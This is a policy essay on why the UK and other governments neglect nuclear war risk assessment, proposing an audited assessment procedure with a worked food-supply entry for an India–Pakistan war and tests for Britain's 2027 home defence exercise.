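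Suppose instead that soot from a war in South Asia ruined harvests across the Northern Hemisphere. The Foreign Office would follow the war, the Ministry of Defence would watch for escalation, the environment department would estimate the food shortage, and the Treasury would have to pay for grain. Each could have a sensible plan that failed because it assumed the others' work would go normally. For instance, the food plan might rely on imports, while the Treasury's plan assumed ordinary prices. According to the UK government's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery*, the Cabinet Office "will consider" how it could help lead departments with such knock-on effects for the highest-impact risks, which is a much weaker commitment than a duty to help.

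In 1984, for example, Britain's defence ministry treated the question of nuclear war's effects as one of prevention, and its agriculture ministry left it to academics. In October the MP Ann Clwyd asked the defence secretary to assess the environmental effects of a nuclear war and publish the results. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, a defence minister replied that the aim of deterrence was to prevent war and that the government was following the scientists' work. A month later an MP asked the agriculture ministry why it was not taking part in the SCOPE study of nuclear war. Its minister answered that independent academics were running the study, that the government awaited their results, and that "no definitive assessment is possible", according to Hansard (1984). In a question recorded in Hansard (1983), Lord Melchett had already pointed out that the only official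 advice to farmers on nuclear war dated from 1958.

Someone in the British government may now be responsible for the question, since someone there wrote the secret scenario for a nuclear attack. The War Book that officials are revising could also close much of the gap, because Sky News reports that it covers all of society's move from peace to war and involves closer coordination between military and civilian authorities.

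Making an agency responsible may not be enough either. The 2022 US law put Homeland Security and FEMA in charge of planning for global catastrophes, but there is still no public sign of the plans it required.

### A government that is part of the hazard

A nuclear-armed government's own weapons, alert levels and threats affect the chance of war, whereas a health ministry that assesses pandemics mostly studies something it did not create. An honest assessment of nuclear risk might therefore find that the government's policy was making the country less safe. The officials who wrote it would work for ministers who had publicly committed themselves to that policy. In the UK government's *A National Endeavour* (2026), ministers call their support for defence nuclear work "absolute".

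In the August 2026 edition of *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a guide for members of Parliament and other interested readers, the Ministry of Defence describes the danger as coming from other states, mainly Russia and China, and the British deterrent as the answer to it. The ministry says the deterrent's purpose is "to preserve peace, prevent coercion, and deter aggression". It also calls the nuclear programme "an engine for jobs and growth", with an estimated 47,600 jobs and more than 6,000 British suppliers. It promises that the weapons will be safe and secure, but doesn't discuss false alarms, the effects of a nuclear war, or what Britain would do if deterrence failed.

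This omission is only weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because the guide is a short summary and officials may discuss these subjects in private. Still, even a short guide could have mentioned them.

British ministers have answered questions about the risk of nuclear war in a similar way for decades. In 1986 a peer asked whether growing scientific support for nuclear winter would lead the government to re-examine its defence policy. Hansard (1986) records the minister's reply that the science was too uncertain for firm conclusions and that the "overriding priority" was to prevent nuclear weapons from being used. In 2019 another peer asked about a UN researcher's warning that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest since the Second World War. *Marquess of Lothian questions government on nuclear weapons use risk*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group CND, reports that the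 defence minister said the risk was no greater than during the Cold War, then turned to the need for the deterrent. The Cold War included the Cuban missile crisis, so the risk could be no greater than it was then and still be very high.

Defenders of this policy, including the Ministry of Defence, reply that deterrence itself reduces the risk of nuclear war. If that is right, submarines are Britain's main spending on preventing nuclear war. Officials add that Britain has already tried restraint, but that its past steps "have not led others to follow suit". Britain keeps only one way of delivering its own nuclear weapons and has the smallest stockpile of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

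This is a serious argument for keeping the weapons, but it doesn't justify failing to study the risk that remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Britain would face a 0.2 per cent annual chance of nuclear attack without its deterrent. The deterrent halves this to 0.1 per cent, but adds 0.02 percentage points through false alarms and accidents. The total falls to 0.12 per cent a year, so the deterrent is worth having, yet the chance of an attack over a century is still 11 per cent. If false alarms and accidents added 0.12 points instead, the total would be 0.22 per cent and the deterrent would make Britain less safe. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a government has to study the risk its own forces create.

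Conflict of interest doesn't fully explain the neglect, because states without nuclear weapons have a mixed record of assessing the danger. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the UN panel, and Switzerland and Finland built shelters for most of their people. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson still had to urge New Zealand's government, in an article for the Public Health Communication Centre, to carry out a national risk assessment of nuclear war. Owning nuclear weapons probably affects which questions officials want to ask, but the United States, which spends more on them than any other country, still paid for the National Academies' reviews.

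### Secrecy

Governments classify war plans so that enemies can't use them. The same rules can keep out the scientists who might notice a mistake.

The best account of this problem is *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords committee that heard 85 witnesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The committee, which included two former defence secretaries used to handling secrets, read the less restricted of the two versions of the National Security Risk Assessment and concluded that much of it should be public. One witness, who chaired a group of public bodies that checked parts of the assessment, said some of those bodies lacked the security clearance to review it fully. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge, said that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority". The committee thought that fear of criticism sometimes led officials to keep things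 secret without good reason.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how wrong an official estimate could be. In 2017 the government expected an emerging infectious disease to kill up to 100 people in Britain. By the time the House of Lords (2023) debated the committee's report, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000. Secrecy explains only part of this mistake, because the estimate was in the public risk register. Outsiders couldn't see how officials had reached it, but few seem to have asked.

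The inquiry's findings also don't apply directly to nuclear war. The committee's remit was "disruptive national hazards", which it distinguished from threats, which involve malicious intent. David Blagden, a security specialist at the University of Exeter, told the committee there were "very good reasons" for some secrecy about malicious risks, but objected to extending it to other risks.

His distinction also applies within nuclear risk, since food estimates are much less sensitive than lists of likely targets. A large volcanic eruption could also cool the planet and ruin harvests, so the environment department could publish a plan for the loss of a third of the world's grain without mentioning war.

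Secrecy can't explain why universities do so little research on nuclear winter, since the main models use public data. Secrecy may also do less harm now than it did in 2021. In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the earlier report. Expert panels with independent chairs now review the estimates for each risk, but outsiders can't check whether the panels for nuclear risks include people who understand farming and climate.

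### Familiarity and numbing

People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without a nuclear war, and it is partly rational to worry less as time passes. Laplace's rule gives an annual risk of 2.3 per cent after the 42 years without one to 1987, and 1.8 per cent after the 55 years to 2000. That drop would justify cutting research by about a quarter, and the end of the Cold War would justify cutting it further, but not the near disappearance of nuclear winter studies for over a decade.

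People may know less about nuclear war than its familiarity suggests. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* describes an opinion poll by Paul Ingram, which found that few people were aware of nuclear winter. Yet public concern can return quickly. Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world* reported that after Russia invaded Ukraine, people worried about nuclear war more than they had in a generation. That counts against the idea that people have simply become used to the danger.

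Another psychological explanation is psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Scientific American's *The Caveman and The Bomb* traces the idea to the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's work with Hiroshima survivors, and the psychologist Paul Slovic has developed it since. A planner affected by it might treat a war that kills five billion people as hardly worse than one that kills 50 million.

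*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which builds on Slovic's work, asked 2,957 Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They could let the war continue and lose American soldiers, or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Overall, 31.6 per cent of those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians supported it, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told that it would kill two million. A twentyfold rise in deaths reduced support by only four percentage points.

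People were somewhat sensitive to the number of deaths. When the ground war would kill 40,000 Americans, half supported the smaller strike and 36 per cent the larger one. People also responded strongly when they could compare the strikes directly. When the researchers later offered both strikes to the people who had first seen only the larger one, support for the larger strike fell from 27.6 to 5.1 per cent. But total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people, now looked like the lesser evil.

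The experiment shows how members of the public choose between ways of fighting a war, not how officials divide budgets or decide what to study. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, which summarizes earlier work by Slovic and Lin, gives examples of numbing among decision makers, such as General Curtis LeMay's wish to drop 750 atomic bombs on the Soviet Union soon after the Second World War. But LeMay may have fully understood how many people would die and accepted it.

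A bigger problem is that numbing doesn't explain why nuclear war gets less attention than other extreme risks, though it may help explain why governments prepare too little for all of them. Slovic (2023) applies the idea to COVID-19, climate change and genocide, and adds nuclear war only as a possibility. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be just as hard to imagine as a nuclear war that did.

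### Ridicule

Officials who prepare the public for nuclear war also risk looking foolish. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told families to build an indoor shelter from doors and bags of earth. Critics mocked it, and in Raymond Briggs's 1982 book *When the Wind Blows* an elderly couple trustingly follow the official advice and die of radiation sickness. More seriously, some opponents thought civil defence made nuclear war more likely by making it seem survivable. So many councils refused to take part in a national exercise in 1982 that the government called it off.

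Something similar happened in July 2022, when New York City's emergency management department released a short video on what to do after a nuclear attack. *What's so funny about nuclear war?* (Wright, 2022) describes the reaction as confusion, dismay and then ridicule. Wright found parts of the video funny too, especially the presenter's cheerful "You've got this!" at the end, but he defended the idea behind it. The video's basic advice to go indoors was right.

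An official who watched this would have learned that giving correct advice could bring a week of jokes, while saying nothing carried no penalty. This is an inference about motives, since no official appears to have admitted cancelling a campaign for fear of ridicule. Ridicule doesn't stop every government. Sweden sent nuclear advice to every household in 2024, and Britain planned a public campaign on preparedness for late 2026. The British minister who announced the campaign gave severe weather and cyberattacks as examples, according to Sky News.

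### Political timing

The statisticians David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman told the House of Lords committee that governments have little reason to prepare for any one major risk, because it is unlikely to occur during their term. On the median expert forecast, the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people in a five-year parliament is about 1.2 per cent. A government that ignored the danger would therefore escape the consequences almost 99 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a pandemic, if a pandemic has an 18 per cent chance of starting in the same period.

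Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that even a dedicated minister for resilience would be "starved of funds", because nobody in that post could persuade the chancellor to spend money on possible future crises instead of current problems.

Britain is nevertheless building nuclear submarines for the 2030s, so the Treasury can plan decades ahead for a war that may never happen. The committee noticed the contrast and urged civil departments to copy national security's emphasis on prevention. Submarines may get more long-term planning partly because they provide jobs now, in places such as Barrow-in-Furness, whereas a grain reserve would employ few people. More than 6,000 firms have a commercial interest in the deterrent, compared with hardly any in planning for its failure.

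A disaster or other major event can make governments think beyond the short term for a while. Britain set up a new health security agency in 2021 because of COVID-19, and founded its AI institute about a year after ChatGPT's release. Such bodies employ people who know the subject and have reason to defend its budget, so governments can keep paying attention to it after the event has passed.

Governments have no recent nuclear war to learn from. In *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the committee, Ord warns that governments tend to prepare "to fight the last war". Britain planned for influenza after the 2009 swine flu outbreak, while countries that had experienced SARS, also caused by a coronavirus, had better plans for COVID-19. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at Cambridge suggest in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* that the climatic effects of a nuclear war may seem as remote to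 some people as a pandemic did before 2020.

Fear of nuclear war can also prompt action. The American law of 2022, the Swedish booklet and the UN panel all came after the invasion of Ukraine, though it wasn't the only reason for them. But the invasion didn't lead to a lasting public body to study the effects of nuclear war.

### What advocates chose to work on

People who campaign on extreme risks also influence which ones governments notice. They have focused on AI and pandemics, perhaps because those fields seemed easier to change than nuclear policy, where governments had fixed positions and large budgets.

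*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), one of the best-known British proposals, gives a different reason. Written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, it describes climate change and nuclear security as perhaps the best-known extreme risks. It devotes its two chapters on specific risks to biosecurity and AI instead, because they "receive much less attention in policy circles".

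Openness to change did influence the timing of their campaign. Ord and colleagues compared public support for preparedness after COVID-19 to an immune response that would fade, and wanted the government to act before that support faded. Avin and colleagues made the clearest statement that one field was more open than others when they told the Lords committee that AI governance was in a "window of opportunity" to set norms.

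Neglect doesn't fully explain the choices either. In his evidence to the Lords, Ord proposed eight small units across government to manage extreme risks. One would deal with extreme climate change, at about £259,000 a year, but none would deal with nuclear war as a whole. The closest was a defence unit, whose tasks included keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Yet Ord gave climate change and nuclear war the same chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and *Future Proof* treats both as well known. This may be because a civil ministry could easily house a climate unit, while the Ministry of Defence would expect to control one on nuclear war, but that is only a guess.

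The reasoning in *Future Proof* was sensible in 2021 if "attention" meant the number of people working on nuclear policy, but it was weaker for the effects of nuclear war, which few of those people studied. It is also out of date, because biosecurity and AI now have their own strategies, staff and budgets. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience still lists nuclear weapon use as "outside our current focus". A small think tank has to specialise, but if every adviser on extreme risks leaves nuclear war to nuclear specialists, and those specialists mostly study deterrence, few people will study the aftermath.

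Advocates probably had a limited effect. They helped bring AI and engineered pandemics to ministers' attention, but nuclear winter research had collapsed in the 1990s, long before any of these proposals.

### Limited control

A government may also put little effort into a danger it can't remove. Britain has fewer than 2 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, and if it gave them all up, Russia and the United States could still destroy each other. An official could reasonably decide that working on the problem would achieve little.

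However, the same is true of pandemics and AI. No country can keep out every virus or stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model. Ord points out that better biosecurity abroad reduces the risk to Britain, so pandemics need international management too. Governments still buy vaccines and test AI models because these measures can reduce some of the harm at home.

They could do the same for nuclear war. The long-term effects would depend heavily on how food systems adapted, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a contribution to the UN panel's work. Scientists have not yet calibrated their crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the charity ALLFED are growing plants under those conditions to see how they respond. Any country with a few laboratories could run similar trials without permission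 from Russia or the United States.

The largest nuclear powers also have considerable control over the likelihood of war. In Barrett and colleagues' model, for example, either the United States or Russia could substantially cut the risk from false alarms by changing where its own submarines patrol. Limited control therefore doesn't explain well why governments would neglect nuclear war more than pandemics or AI, though a mistaken belief that nothing can be done might still discourage officials.

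### Signs an outsider could check

"Documented" in the table means that there is direct evidence from officials, an inquiry or an experiment. In most cases this evidence shows that the mechanism exists, but its effect on nuclear planning is an inference.

| Cause | Evidence | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Divided ownership | Documented in Britain in 1984; inferred today | Each department says another one estimates food supplies after a nuclear war |
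| Conflict of interest | Official framing documented; motive inferred | Assessments treat foreign weapons as a source of risk but never the government's own |
| Secrecy | Documented for civil risks; harm to nuclear planning inferred | Officials withhold a food estimate without explaining how an enemy could use it |
| Familiarity and numbing | Numbing documented in surveys of the public; effect on officials inferred | Officials propose the same preparations for a war with 50 million deaths and one with five billion |
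| Ridicule | Public reaction documented; effect on officials inferred | Campaigns explain floods and power cuts but leave out fallout |
| Political timing | Weak incentives documented by the Lords inquiry; effect on nuclear planning inferred | New nuclear bodies appear after a crisis and close within a few years |
| Advocates' choices | Stated reasons documented; effect on governments inferred | Proposals on extreme risks mention nuclear weapons only in connection with AI |
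| Limited control | Inferred, with weak support | A government blames other states' arsenals but also neglects food reserves |

Some signs of neglect fit more than one cause, so an outsider would need to ask a precise question to tell the causes apart. A member of Parliament could ask the environment department how much food Britain would have in the second year after a war between India and Pakistan. If the department had an estimate but refused to release it, the obvious problem would be secrecy. If it had no estimate and referred the question to the Ministry of Defence, the problem would be unclear responsibility, as it was in 1984.

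## How a government could assess nuclear risk better

Officials could estimate Britain's food supply after a nuclear war far from Britain without waiting for better climate models. The estimate would be rough, but if they wrote down their assumptions, it would be good enough to start planning with, and outsiders could see which ones to dispute. The procedure below applies the same approach to nuclear war as a whole. It uses Britain as the example because Britain already has a risk register in which to record the results, but other governments could follow nearly all of it.

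### A procedure with checks

| Step | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Name a risk owner outside the nuclear command | One named official, not from the defence ministry, signs the assessment |
| Define several wars | The scenarios include a war abroad and a full exchange |
| Estimate probabilities | Each war has a range for 2, 30 and 100 years |
| Estimate deaths | Separate figures for home and worldwide, and for explosions, fallout and hunger |
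| Record disagreement | The file holds every expert's estimate and reasons, as well as the median |
| Publish | Officials give a specific reason for each number they withhold |
| Invite challenge | Outsiders with security clearance have read the secret parts and filed their objections |
| Name a decision | Each scenario ends with a choice for a minister and a review date |

In Britain, the Cabinet Office could take the lead on nuclear risk, with the Ministry of Defence supplying intelligence and the environment department estimating food supplies. This would not require a new body. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), from a House of Lords inquiry, ministers and officials say that since Covid-19 the Cabinet Office has led on catastrophes that spread across sectors. The Cabinet Office would not be fully independent, since it serves the prime minister,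 who decides whether Britain uses its nuclear weapons. But its emergency planners don't run the submarines that carry the weapons or defend the submarine budget.

Four scenarios would cover most of the risk: a single detonation, a regional war abroad, a limited attack on Britain or an ally, and a full exchange. If an event escalates from one scenario to another, officials should count it only once, under the largest scenario it reaches, so that they can add the probabilities. The Cabinet Office could adopt this approach during its current review of the method for the secret national assessment, which is considering whether to use several scenarios for each risk. It plans to make changes from 2027.

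The 30-year range is for decisions about grain stores or fuel refineries, for which the register's periods are too short, and the 100-year range shows the cumulative risk. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which Toby Ord wrote with the heads of two research centres, also recommends that the government look well beyond two years.

A single summary figure can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose five specialists put the chance of a war at 0.1 per cent and five put it at 2 per cent. The median is 1.05 per cent, which none of them believes. A minister should see both groups' figures and their reasons. Scouras says that no single person is an expert on everything that determines the risk of a nuclear attack. It would therefore be better to ask specialists about their own fields than to ask all of them for the overall risk. Specialists on South Asia could estimate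 how likely a war there is, fire scientists how much soot it would produce, and crop scientists how it would affect harvests.

The UK government already has a rule on publication. In its 2023 risk register, it wrote that it had left out information only where it had a specific reason, such as national security. It also set a precedent for publishing part of a secret assessment in January 2026, when it released a redacted intelligence assessment of ecosystem collapse. It did so only after a campaign group made a freedom of information request, as an MP complained in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The government has since commissioned a three-year research programme on ecosystem collapse.

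For the parts that stay secret, the Cabinet Office has promised independent panels to examine plans for the most damaging crises, and it tested the idea in December 2025. It also set up a "red team", a group whose job is to find faults, for its 2026 review of 23 emergency capabilities. It has not said whether the panels will cover nuclear war. If they do, an auditor should check that they include experts on crops and fires.

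### A sample entry for a distant war

The entry below covers a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. An asterisk marks a number assumed for illustration. The other numbers come from Xia and colleagues, come from figures given earlier, or are calculated from other numbers in the entry.

The chance of the war is 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year*. If the annual risk never changes, the chance is 0.1 to 1 per cent over two years, 1.5 to 14 per cent over 30 years and 5 to 39 per cent over a century*.

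| | Little soot | 5 Tg | 16 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, given the war | 60%* | 30%* | 10%* |
| Weapons on cities | 100* | 100 | 250 |
| Direct deaths worldwide | 27 million | 27 million | 52 million |
| Hunger deaths worldwide | 5 million* | Up to 255 million | Up to 926 million |
| British harvest lost | 0%* | 10%* | 25%* |
| British food imports lost | 10%* | 40%* | 70%* |
| British food supply, compared with normal | 96% | 78% | 57% |

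If the war happens, weighting the three cases by their probabilities gives an expected toll of about 200 million deaths worldwide, 85 per cent of them from hunger. This is an upper limit because Xia and colleagues assume that all food trade stops.

Nobody in Britain would die in the explosions, so the British estimate depends on food. The entry assumes that imports, about 40 per cent of what Britain eats, provide the same share of its calories*. In the 16 Tg case, home farms would supply 45 per cent of Britain's normal calories (0.60 × 0.75) and imports 12 per cent (0.40 × 0.30), for a total of 57 per cent.

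Suppose people could manage on 80 per cent* of the normal food supply with rationing and less waste. Britain would fall just short of this in the 5 Tg case and far short in the 16 Tg case. Eating some of the grain normally fed to animals might add 15 percentage points*, which would close the gap in the 5 Tg case and raise the supply to 72 per cent in the 16 Tg case. People would still lack a tenth of the food they needed, equivalent to the needs of 6.9 million people. If this lasted two years*, it might kill a million*.

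A plan to divert animal feed would cost very little to write, so a minister should order one at once. Carrying it out would take work, because farmers would have to slaughter many animals quickly. Slaughterhouses use carbon dioxide, and Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the National Resilience Committee that Britain had trouble with the supply during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. The plan should therefore cover carbon dioxide supply, because it could otherwise fail in its first month.

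A grain reserve is a harder choice. At a quarter of a tonne per person per year*, covering the remaining gap for two years would take about 3.5 million tonnes. At £35 a tonne per year* for storage and financing, the reserve would cost about £120 million a year. The expected number of lives it would save each year is:

low: 0.0005 × 0.10 × 1 million = 50

high: 0.005 × 0.10 × 1 million = 500

The cost per life saved is then between £240,000 and £2.4 million. If the government will pay up to £2 million* to prevent a death, the reserve easily meets that threshold at £240,000 but narrowly misses it at £2.4 million.

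The entry also shows that the most important uncertainty is the chance of the 16 Tg case. Across the whole range, the reserve would fail if better data on city fuel cut that chance from 10 to 1 per cent, and pass if the chance were 30 per cent. A survey of how much there is to burn in a few South Asian cities could therefore settle the decision, and would probably cost less than one year of the reserve.

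Counting other disasters could also settle whether the reserve is worth funding. If a volcanic eruption or crop disease had a 0.02 per cent chance a year* of causing the same shortage, the reserve would save another 200 expected lives a year. Its cost per life saved would then be between about £170,000 and £480,000, well under the limit even if nuclear war is unlikely. This is the best argument for food plans that cover several kinds of catastrophe. An assessor who counts only the lives the reserve would save after a nuclear war, or only those it would save after an eruption, will undervalue it.

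The same applies to plans for infrastructure. The government now has a map of Britain's critical infrastructure and who depends on it. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies, told the committee that during the Middle East conflict the government could describe the likely effects on the first day. Officials could use the map to ask what Britain would lose if the ports of Karachi and Mumbai closed, or if insurers stopped covering ships in the Indian Ocean.

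### Three lines of defence

Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, sets out the best-known British plan for making someone answerable for extreme risks. He borrows the structure from finance:

1. Departments manage their own risks, with help from eight new units of two to six civil servants.
2. A chief risk officer, with a small office, assigns each risk to a minister and holds that minister to account.
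3. An independent institute of 13 people, outside government and able to raise its own money, audits the work.

The whole plan would cost £8.26 million a year at 2021 prices, less than Britain spends on its nuclear weapons in eight hours. About half would pay for staff and half for the first projects.

The second line would address the problem that arose in 1984, when neither the defence ministry nor the agriculture ministry would assess the effects of a nuclear war. A chief risk officer could have told one minister to produce an estimate. The officer would report to both the head of the civil service and an oversight committee chaired by the head of the institute. If an assessment found that government policy was raising the risk, the officer could then take the finding to someone outside the government.

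The plan would need changes to work for nuclear war. None of the eight units covers it, and the institute's six specialists include one on defence but none on food. Ord asks for security clearance for a team that would rehearse cyberattacks, but not for the institute. Without clearance, the institute could check an estimate of Britain's food supply but not the secret scenario for an attack on Britain. A ninth unit for nuclear war, in the Cabinet Office or the environment department, would cost little if it were the size of the others. Clearing three or four of the institute's staff would also cost little.

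People with clearance to read a secret document can't explain in public what is wrong with it. They could still publish a short statement each year on whether they had seen everything they asked for and whether they thought the estimates of deaths were reasonable. If the government refused to let them publish even that, the public would learn something from the refusal.

Ministers prefer the present system. Eagle told the committee that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, and that a separate agency would have to prepare for everything without specialist knowledge. Hargreaves added that departments would come to see resilience as somebody else's job. Both are sound objections to an agency that takes over planning, but they are much weaker against an auditor, because departments would still do the planning and the auditor would check it. CSER says that a chief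 risk officer, like a conductor who doesn't need to play every instrument, wouldn't need specialist knowledge of every sector.

The government has arguably built parts of the second and third lines already, through the Cabinet Office's wider role and the new panels. But the Cabinet Office convenes the panels that judge its own system. That may be good enough for floods, but an assessment of nuclear war needs a reviewer whom ministers can't drop.

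### Whether preparing for a war makes it likelier

The most serious objection is that leaders may be more willing to risk a nuclear war if they expect their country to survive it. Scouras raises this problem for cuts in nuclear arsenals. Deterrence depends partly on the fear that any use of nuclear weapons could end in a holocaust, so limiting how destructive a war could be might also make one more likely. The same reasoning applies to shelters and food.

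A measure that would save one in a hundred of the people a war would otherwise kill does net harm if it raises the chance of war by just over 1 per cent, for example from 0.50 to 0.506 per cent a year. Nobody could detect a change that small, so the objection is hard to dismiss even for modest measures.

Whether preparing for nuclear war makes it more likely depends on whose decisions the preparation would change. India and Pakistan won't fight more readily because Britain has stored grain, so preparing for a distant war involves almost no trade-off. In a war involving Britain, a prime minister would still expect to lose most large cities, so a full grain reserve is unlikely to make them more willing to fight. The worry is much stronger for missile defence. Britain plans to spend more than £1 billion on it, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026).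 An enemy might see a combination of missile defence, mass shelters and accurate missiles as preparation for a first strike. An assessor should record each measure's possible effect on the likelihood of war, and give priority to measures that would help in a distant war.

The trade-off is not a reason to avoid studying the consequences. Scouras reports that the US Defense Department leaves nuclear winter out of its planning, and that the department argues the prospect of it strengthens deterrence. But nuclear winter can deter only leaders who believe it could happen. If the department is right, publishing good estimates should make war less likely.

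There is little direct evidence about how civil preparation affects leaders in a crisis. *Making Sense of Home Defence* (2026), from the University of Exeter centre CPUDS, calls for the government's "national conversation" on defence to include whether a stronger defence posture makes war more likely. That conversation would be a good place to discuss shelters as well.

### Adversaries and false confidence

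Published estimates could also help or frighten an enemy. The risk of helping one is probably one reason Britain keeps its scenario secret. If Britain published a rise in its estimate of the chance of war with Russia, from 1 to 5 per cent, Moscow might think Britain was preparing to fight. Military exercises can have this effect too. In 1983 the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

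Most of the danger in publishing a nuclear risk assessment comes from its details and timing. The government could keep targets and weak points secret, and publish on a fixed date each year so that no release looks like a response to a crisis. It could publish the full entry for a nuclear war far from Britain. The case for publishing the probability of an attack on Britain is less clear, and keeping it secret is reasonable if outsiders with security clearance can examine it.

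Eagle, a minister, also said the government didn't want to frighten people. But Hargreaves told the same hearing that officials had learned from Covid-19 to give the public more information, because people use it more intelligently than officials had assumed.

Numbers can also make officials feel they know more than they do. In 2023, a peer reminded the House of Lords that Hargreaves had said other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard. In that same assessment, the estimated death toll from a new infectious disease was up to 100 people. A precise-looking table for nuclear war could mislead ministers in the same way, especially since a summary for the Treasury would probably omit the asterisks in the sample entry.

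A range with written reasons gives partial protection. If the estimate had been "100 to 500,000 deaths, depending on how the disease spreads", somebody would have had to ask what the higher figure meant for hospitals. A range can still be too narrow, so officials should also ask their experts to forecast events that will resolve within a year, such as a nuclear test or a border clash, and score the forecasts. Poor scores would be a reason to widen the range, though good scores wouldn't prove that the experts were right about nuclear war.

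Refusing to give numbers would not remove the problem, since a grain reserve of zero is also a judgement about the risk.

### What the 2027 exercise would have to test

Britain could try some of this in its 2027 home defence exercise. Darren Jones, the minister in charge of resilience, has promised to "rigorously test" the country's plans for hostilities that affect the homeland, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades*. The exercise will rehearse the response to hybrid attacks and try out the new War Book (Langford, 2026, *Britain's biggest home defence drill named Albiston Shadow*). The government has committed to finishing the rewrite of the War Book by the end of 2026 (Allison, 2026, *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year*).

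None of the official descriptions mentions a nuclear explosion. Hybrid attacks are a sensible main subject, since Britain already faces them. The exercise is also due to run alongside a NATO one, and after Able Archer, officials have good reason to be careful about simulating a nuclear war with Russia. To count as progress on nuclear risk, though, it would have to include at least these tests:

- **A nuclear war abroad.** On one day, players learn that India and Pakistan have used nuclear weapons on cities. This shouldn't alarm Russia, and it would show whether anyone in Whitehall owns the problem.
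- **A jump in time.** The next session takes place a year later, after a poor harvest. Ministers must decide on rationing, animal feed and export bans, using one shared estimate of the food supply.
- **Advice on fallout.** Officials have an hour to tell people to stay indoors, with the power off in some areas. Local responders must cope without help from neighbouring regions.
- **Ministers in their own roles.** They take the decisions themselves, with conflicting reports and little time, rather than sending deputies.

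Public advice may be the most awkward test. Eagle has ruled out sending a pamphlet to every household, and she recalled that an earlier one about nuclear attack was "widely ridiculed". Ministers do want households to keep 72 hours of supplies, which would be about right for sheltering from fallout. But people are less likely to stay indoors if nobody has told them why.

Outsiders should watch the exercise, and the government should publish what went wrong, with a named official and a deadline for each fix. The government is already doing part of this for Exercise Pegasus, its recent pandemic exercise. The first findings went into the pandemic strategy of March 2026, and the Cabinet Office aims to produce a full report this winter. Some findings from the home defence exercise must stay secret, but the whole food session could be public.
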